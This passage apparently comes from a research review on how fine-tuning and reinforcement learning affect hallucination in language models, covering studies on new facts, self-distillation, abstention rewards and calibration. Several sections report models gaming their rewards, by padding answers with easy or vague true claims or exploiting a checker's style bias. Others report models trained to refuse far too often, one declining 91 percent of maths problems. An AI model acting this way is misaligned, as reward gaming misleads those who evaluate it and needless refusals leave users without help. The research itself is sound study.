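Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the questions by the 170 answers each received.

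| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | right for every prompt | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | right for some prompts | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
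| Unknown | never right | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The method misses hidden knowledge, but it measured recall well. Even after fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the score measured how well the model used what it already knew. The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model reproduced most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and test accuracy had fallen more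 for datasets with a higher proportion of unknown facts.

A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*.

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0 percent at its best to 38.8 percent at the end.

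Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the training data. Learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could cause errors on "Who founded Y?", although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller on these new question types, at −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's view that the model learns to answer without a basis.

Accuracy also depends on which known facts the training includes. At the best stopping point, a model trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5 percent, and one trained only on maybe-known facts scored 43.6 percent. Most of the gain came from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1 to 69.9 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore help a model state facts it knows but gives unreliably, if the examples include such facts.

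In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model answered 58.7 percent of test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. It was therefore correct on about 36 percent of all questions, compared with 43 percent for the model trained on the real answers, but wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent. Unlike before, longer training did not lower accuracy on the questions the model answered, though it answered slightly fewer questions.

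### What new facts do to old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using only the two extreme categories. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training data. Any errors above the initial level are therefore on facts the model could reliably state before training.

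During the first one or two passes the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the untouched facts peaked at 93 percent. As it then began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. In a second run without the new facts, it stayed at about 96 percent, so the new facts caused the loss and fine-tuning on questions and answers did no damage by itself. Goldberg's readers were right that training all the weights can teach a model new facts, since this one learned 95 percent of them, but it also became less accurate about other things.

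Kaplan and colleagues next tried updating only some of the weights. Each layer of these models has attention heads and a feed-forward network, which transforms the hidden state at each word. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward networks in particular to storing facts.

| Weights updated | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Untouched known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
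| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the format and preserved its old knowledge, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Updating only part of each feed-forward network gave results in between. With one of these parts, the model learned 24 percent of the new facts and kept 88 percent accuracy on the untouched ones. The loss of old knowledge thus depended on how many new facts the model learned, whichever weights were trained. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training only the attention weights no longer prevented the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one of the attention weight matrices. A developer would have to check again which weights to train for each model.

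Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64 to 43 percent on maybe-known facts. Leaving out the new facts mostly prevented this, but it lowered accuracy on weakly known facts. After training on highly known facts alone, the model answered only 4 to 5 percent of weakly known questions correctly, compared with 15 to 17 percent before training and about 14 percent after training on the full mixture. Training on only the best-known facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve, which is another reason to include facts that the model knows less well.

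### Keeping the model close to an earlier copy

Some developers do need to add facts. For them, Kaplan and colleagues adapted self-distillation, an older technique in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format. They then froze a copy as the teacher and continued training the model, now the student, on known and unknown facts together. The student's loss has two parts:

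*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_distill

*L*_distill = average over tokens of τ² Σ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

*L*_task is the usual next-token penalty. *L*_distill is a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model, and λ sets its strength. *q* and *p* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token *v*. Before comparing them, the software divides the raw scores behind both sets of probabilities by the temperature τ. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 78, 20 and 2. The penalty then concentrates on the most likely tokens.

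When λ = τ = 1, a model can learn a new fact while staying close to its teacher. Suppose the teacher, asked which country an unfamiliar town is in, gives Italy 60 percent, Greece 10 percent and other countries 30 percent. If the training answer is Greece, ordinary training pushes its probability towards 100 percent. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and 100 percent for Greece, which gives Greece 55 percent, Italy 30 percent and other countries 15 percent. Greece is now the most likely answer, and the other answers keep the same proportions relative to each other.

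In the main experiment, self-distillation left accuracy on the untouched facts at 90.8 percent, about 2 points below the peak. Methods that directly restrict changes to the weights left that accuracy between 80 and 84 percent. With self-distillation, the model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, barely fewer than with ordinary training. The results also depended on when the teacher was copied from the model. A copy made before any fine-tuning had not learned the format and gave the worst results, while copies made after the first pass had already begun to lose facts.

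In ordinary instruction data, facts appear less explicitly, within explanations and recommendations. To test this case, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers. They used a larger model to score the quality of its replies to 200 instructions, and 229 questions to measure how well it retained facts it had learned before this fine-tuning.

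| Training | Replies preferred over reference answers | Known facts at the end | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

The pattern is the same, but the evidence is weaker. The ordinary run ended only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of six questions out of 229. Its accuracy had peaked at 86.9 percent after the third of five passes, so stopping there would have avoided the loss, as early stopping did for Gekhman and colleagues. The preference scores vary by 1 or 2 points between runs, so we can't conclude that self-distillation improved the replies.

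### Copied behaviour, full capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the forgetting. If the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman argued, all unknown facts should do similar damage. If the model has nearly filled a fixed capacity for facts, damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subject. The third explanation is interference. If a model represents similar things with similar hidden states, learning about a new city could corrupt what it knows about other cities, while learning about something quite different would not.

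In one experiment, researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. One version used names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every invented fact in both versions, at sizes from 1,000 facts to a million. At a million facts, training on the name-like places lowered accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning data by about 39 points, compared with about 4 for the random identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones made little difference, so the damage depended on the place names.

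A simple capacity limit can't explain this, because the model stored equally many facts in both versions. Before any training, Kaplan and colleagues measured how closely the model's hidden states for four kinds of invented name resembled those for real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. The damage also rose steadily with this similarity.

| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on untouched facts |
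|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In every run, the hidden states for untouched places drifted about 5 percent from their original direction while the model learned the format. The drift stopped there when the model learned random identifiers, or when it learned name-like places through self-distillation. When it learned name-like places without self-distillation, the drift continued to about 11 percent.

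Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has a vector *k* and each answer a vector *u*. Learning that a new place *j* has the answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old place *h* by

η × [*u*_y · (*u*_a − *ū*)] × (*k*_j · *k*_h),

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The middle factor determines which answers gain, and the last is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, and seven times as much at an overlap of 0.7 as at 0.1. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece overtakes Italy. This would also explain why self-distillation works better than restricting the weights. It directly limits changes to the probabilities of competing answers, while a limit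 on the weights applies equally to harmful and harmless changes.

The formula gives the right order when the number of new facts is fixed, but it does poorly when that number varies. It implies that the risk grows with the number of facts times their average squared overlap. If cosine similarities are used as the overlaps, this product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done much more damage, but they lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the places by about 10. Perhaps much of the similarity comes from something that all hidden states share, which would not cause interference.

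The experiment is also weaker evidence against the copied-behaviour explanation than against the full-capacity one. A string like Loc_fcfb46ee looks so unlike a place name that a model might learn to guess about such strings and still answer normally about Milan. And the test covered only facts that the model knew well, whereas Schulman was concerned with questions it can't answer. Interference explains how a model loses facts, but a model may also learn a habit of guessing. *PRISM* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, mentions a further possibility, citing work by Ghosal and colleagues in which training on poorly stored facts led models to neglect the subject of a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when they had the relevant knowledge.

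### Training on the model's own answers

Long answers provide evidence about guessing because a model writing a biography can make more or fewer claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. They then trained models on these biographies and tested the models on biographies of 183 other people.

| Model | Supported claims | Correct and false claims per biography |
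|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 and 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 and 15.9 |
| Trained to imitate its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 and 21.8 |
| Trained to imitate biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 and 23.7 |
| Trained to prefer its more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 and 20.7 |
| Trained to prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 and 34.9 |

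The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, but training on them made the model less accurate. The difference was only about 2 points in supervised fine-tuning but 18 in preference training, where the model that learned to prefer these biographies made many more claims and got fewer of them right. It had apparently learned to write in detail without acquiring the knowledge behind the details, which is closer to Schulman's prediction than to forgetting.

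Lin and colleagues therefore built FLAME, a training method that treats requests for facts separately. A model first classifies each instruction as requiring a factual answer ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") or not (a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon). The base model writes the training answers for factual instructions, guided by five similar examples, and people write the answers for the rest. A second stage of preference training rewards helpfulness on all instructions and adds a separate comparison for accuracy on the factual ones.

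Compared with training Llama-2 70B on human answers throughout, the first stage raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7 to 49.5 percent. On general instructions, a judge preferred its replies 51.2 percent of the time. That figure was 48.1 percent when the model's own answers replaced the human ones for every instruction, so the separation helped keep the replies useful. After both stages of FLAME, biographies averaged 28.5 false claims, compared with 35.0 after standard training, and slightly more correct ones (25.9 compared with 24.6). None of these tests measured the quality or variety of the model's stories.

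A newer test did not reproduce the benefit of the first stage. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 instructions from the same collection and had it write 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME's first stage | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
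| Human answers without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Human answers without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Becker and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own answers may reinforce the mistakes in them. Removing improbable claims from human answers worked better. Judging by the figures, this cut unsupported claims by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100, with almost no loss of supported ones.

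The last method in the table, Recall Rewrite, checks each claim more thoroughly. Another model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. About 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge passed. The trained model had the highest share of supported claims, but it declined about half the biographies and made half as many supported claims in total. Almost all its refusals were about people and things on which the ordinary model hallucinated, though some were about well-known subjects. Some of this caution may be direct imitation, because the rewritten training answers include refusals wherever too little of the original answer remained.

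Truth-oriented fine-tuning is therefore safer when it draws out what a model already knows than when it adds facts by imitation. Suitable training answers contain claims the model can recall, including some it recalls only part of the time. If the model must also learn new facts, the evidence supports anchoring it to a copy that has learned the format but not yet the facts, although Kaplan and colleagues tested this only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining better suited to adding knowledge. Goldberg drew a different conclusion from Schulman's argument, that developers should use reinforcement learning because it penalises bad guesses.

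## Rewarding accuracy and permitting "I don't know"

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker compares them with evidence, a formula turns each comparison into a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether this discourages guessing depends on the formula, especially on the score it gives "I don't know".

### Ranking a model's own answers

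An early version went through these steps only once and used preference training for the update. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people and six answers to each of 1,200 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split the texts into single claims. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography, so Tian and colleagues scored the claims automatically, in one of two ways:

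- With a reference: a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the text's score is the share of claims supported.
- Without a reference: GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the Llama model answers it 20 times. If 15 answers say the cello, the claim scores 0.75. The text's score is the average over its claims.

The second score needs no outside evidence, but it measures only how consistently the model gives an answer. A misconception that the model repeats every time would score 1.

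Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, and in each pair the text with the higher score counts as the better one. Training then minimises

−log σ(β log [*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)] − β log [*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*)]),

where *w* is the better text, *l* the worse one, *p* the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ the probability before training. The loss falls when the better text gains probability relative to the worse one. The resulting model's error rate was 58 percent lower than that of Llama-2-Chat, an ordinary chat model of the same size, on biographies and 40 percent lower on medical questions. Compared with a model that had only learned to imitate the sampled texts, the one trained on Wikipedia-scored pairs made more correct statements and fewer false ones. Training on confidence-scored pairs came close to this.

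Because the loss depends only on a difference, training can also lower it by making both texts less probable. This matters when the true answer starts out very improbable. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) paired correct facts from a database with the wrong answers that base models found most likely. Preference training alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA's short questions from 16.3 to 13.1 percent. Adding the ordinary next-token penalty on the correct answers raised it to 48.6 percent, while that penalty without the pairs gave 38.5 percent. This method trains on the correct answers, so it may mostly teach the model new facts rather than help it use those it already knows.

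Preference pairs also go out of date, because they contain the errors the model made before training, and training soon changes which errors it makes. Reinforcement learning collects new answers from the model throughout training.

### Paying for the share of supported claims

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward *r* becomes an advantage,

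*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two good answers get an advantage of +1.7 and the others get −0.6. The update makes the two good answers more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

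For long texts, an obvious reward is the share of claims that search results support. Xilun Chen and colleagues proposed a graded reward of this kind in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). But a model can raise the share without correcting anything. A biography with six supported and four unsupported claims scores 0.6. Adding ten easy, true claims about the person's home country raises the score to 0.8. Replacing everything with remarks such as "she made important contributions to her field" may raise it to 1.

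In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with the graded reward. The model made fewer false claims, but it shifted towards true statements irrelevant to the request and general remarks that were hard to get wrong. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

### Paying only for texts without errors

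Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler reward. A response earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding easy truths to a flawed biography doesn't raise its reward, because one wrong date still makes the reward 0.

The prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models, filtered for requests whose answers contain checkable facts. Chen and colleagues stored up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, the model wrote eight responses per prompt, and a search program picked the eight passages most relevant to each response. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each response as a whole against its passages, which made training two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. Qwen3-32B ignores claims that the passages do not mention, so an invented detail about an obscure subject can pass.

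The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The long texts were biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short answers were to questions from PopQA and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

| Training | Wrong claims in long texts | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
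|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating its most accurate responses | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training on accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors most and left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. Rewarding general quality increased the share of wrong claims in long texts, apparently because the judge's scores depended more on detail than on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample response, its quality score rose by only 0.1 out of 10.

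Chen and colleagues used the skill tests to decide when to stop training, so every method's scores may be slightly inflated. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 points on the larger model.

Under the binary reward, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the drop was in incorrect claims.

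The reward itself doesn't guarantee this. A single safe sentence earns as much as a detailed, accurate page, and only the KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier, fuller way of writing. When Chen and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, a beta of 0.001 made responses so short that they lost on AlpacaEval, while 0.003 prevented the problem. The right strength probably depends on the model, since the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its score. The KL penalty also affects how varied a model's writing is.

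Chen and colleagues also tried other rewards. Rounding the graded score to 0 or 1 at a threshold of one half still hurt response quality. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicts also hurt quality and again led to true but less relevant statements. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker let the model exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. They conclude that the reward has to be based on the response as a whole, with no partial credit.

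A second study casts some doubt on that explanation. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also rewarded long answers only when every claim was supported, with small deductions for formatting errors and thin content, but they used no KL penalty. On LongFact, a set of open questions, Qwen3-4B's average answer shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7, while the share of correct claims rose from 89.9 to 97.3 percent. By these figures, the average answer lost about six correct claims and two wrong ones. A graded version of the reward did about as well on accuracy. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore not enough to preserve detail, and the KL penalty may have done more to preserve it in the first study. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the number of claims to make answers longer again, accuracy dropped.

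### Fewer errors with the same knowledge

On PopQA, a set of short questions, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that training reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of all questions and raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The trained model declined 55.2 percent of the questions and attempted the other 44.8 percent, so it answered 18.0 percent of all questions correctly.

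| PopQA | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| After training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

The model chose which questions to decline far better than chance. It attempted about half as many as before, and declining at random would have halved its correct answers to about 10 percent, but its correct answers fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

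When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2 percent before training and 20.6 percent after. On GPQA, it rose from 48.2 to 48.8 percent. Training made the model much more truthful, with no loss of knowledge and almost no gain.

It may seem odd that the model still answered anything, since "I don't know" contradicts no document and always earns 1. The KL penalty explains this too. In theory, the best compromise between reward and penalty gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

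*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β).

Correct answers and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so training raises their probabilities by the same factor, while the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, answers wrongly 35 percent, and declines 5 percent. The ideal trained model answers it correctly 92 percent of the time. If the original figures are 2, 90 and 8 percent, the ideal model declines 80 percent of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a model can learn to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong. The original model must sometimes say "I don't know" for this to work, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

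### Why models guess

Most post-training and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models keep guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The share of facts seen once indicates how many facts the data leave out, and a model that imitates the data will also produce dates for people whose birthdays are missing. Such errors are not inevitable after post-training, since a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't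 know" would never make them.

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but tests that score a blank the same as a wrong answer discourage this. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks higher than the one that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

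Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model that is 80 percent sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline. Because the instructions name the threshold, a single model can be best at every setting by adjusting its caution. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model wins under one scoring rule and a bold one under another.

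### Pricing abstention in the reward

The same calculation applies to any training reward. If a correct answer earns *R*, a wrong one *W* and abstention *A*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds (*A* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
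| Small payment for declining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Three-valued | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Threshold of 75 percent | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| No contradiction found | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues used the second reward for short questions. The last is Chen and colleagues' binary reward, under which answering never gets a higher reward than declining, so the KL penalty has to keep the model from always declining.

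*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the three-valued reward. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. An accuracy-only reward scores them the same, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher advantage than the wrong answer. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer gets a higher advantage than the abstention, so training discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

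Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents. The remainder is abstentions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
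| Accuracy-only reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The accuracy-only reward eliminated abstention. Correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2, roughly as the guessing argument implies. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct answers by about one point. On Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell further, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent, while wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent.

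Imitation taught caution much less selectively. To prepare the third model in the table, Wei and colleagues asked each training question 256 times and changed the target to "I don't know" if no answer was correct. The model declined about as often as the one with the three-valued reward but lost 12 points of correct answers. Training by imitation also led to refusals on unrelated tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way declined 91 percent of the problems and solved 2 percent, down from 83 percent solved before training. The model with the three-valued reward solved 85 percent.

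Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for abstaining. These tests used CRAG with retrieved documents, and the thresholds follow from the formula above.

| Payment for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it again to 75 percent removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. The 50 percent threshold therefore gives the best net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one correct answer. A hospital might reasonably prefer the 75 percent threshold, since a wrong answer may do more harm there than a missing one.

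### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A fixed threshold suits some users and not others. Calibration rewards avoid the choice by having the model give an answer together with a number *q*, its confidence that the answer is right. Software or a reader can then ignore answers below whatever level the situation requires. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, bases such a reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

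*r* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model earns most on average by reporting *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model gains both by finding better answers and by judging them accurately.

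Some scoring rules for confidence lack that second property. The logarithmic rule, which adds log *q* to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, also rewards honest confidence. But an answer with a 40 percent chance of being right then has an expected reward of about −0.27, whereas a deliberately nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic rule gave such nonsense answers to nearly every question, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. When trained with the Brier score instead, the model got 34.4 percent right, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average.

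### Whether rewards improve recall

Chen and colleagues found almost no gain in knowledge, but their reward gave "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. Studies that reward only correct answers have found better recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

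| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Preference training | 64.4% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 10 points on average across the three models, excluding SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of questions. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, it raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 34.6 to 49.6 percent. The gains carried over when Yang and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on another. In a sample of 200 answers, human judges agreed with every answer that the checker had accepted, which suggests that the gains were not inflated by a lenient checker.

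The trained models mostly gave answers they could already produce occasionally. Yang and colleagues had asked each test question 128 times before training. Among questions that a model got wrong at first, training fixed about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 correct attempts out of 128, but only 6 to 13 percent of those with no correct attempts. One or two attempts after training were about as likely to include the correct answer as 16 or 32 attempts before, and with 256 attempts each, the difference nearly disappeared. A majority vote over 32 attempts helped the original models little because their most frequent answer was often wrong. Training changed which answer the models were most likely to give, even for facts that weren't in the training data.

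The most useful training questions were ones that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on these alone, about 18 percent of the data, produced 83 percent of the full gain, while training on questions the model usually got right produced 31 percent. This looks like the reverse of what Gekhman and colleagues found for imitation, where learning unknown facts did harm. But in reinforcement learning, a model never sees the correct answer. It earns a reward only if it eventually produces that answer itself, which is more likely for a fact it has stored but rarely recalls. When almost no attempt succeeds, as on SimpleQA, training has almost nothing to reinforce.

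Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recall from learning more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts whose subject and answer never occur together in a large sample of web text, so the model had presumably never learned them. They then tested it on facts that are common in such text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test facts involved different kinds of relation, such as birthplace or occupation. Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0 to 10.1 percent with reinforcement learning and to 1.0 percent with supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

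To find out why, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time. Having the model imitate its own correct answers, collected once before training, raised recall to only 2.4 percent. Collecting new ones throughout training raised it to 9.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from full reinforcement learning. This suggests that the gain comes from training on fresh correct answers, and that penalizing wrong ones adds little. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, repeatedly imitating fresh correct answers raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions to only 36.7 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for reinforcement learning.

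Models that reason before answering also benefit. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on TriviaQA, from 30.7 to 34.9 on Natural Questions and from 25.5 to 27.6 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The gain on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1, was not statistically significant. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or phrase. Under exact matching, TriviaQA accuracy appeared to rise from 36.5 to 63.6 percent, but much of that gain came from the model learning to answer in the expected format. The reasoning did not become noticeably better, and often the trained model simply wrote the correct answer sooner.

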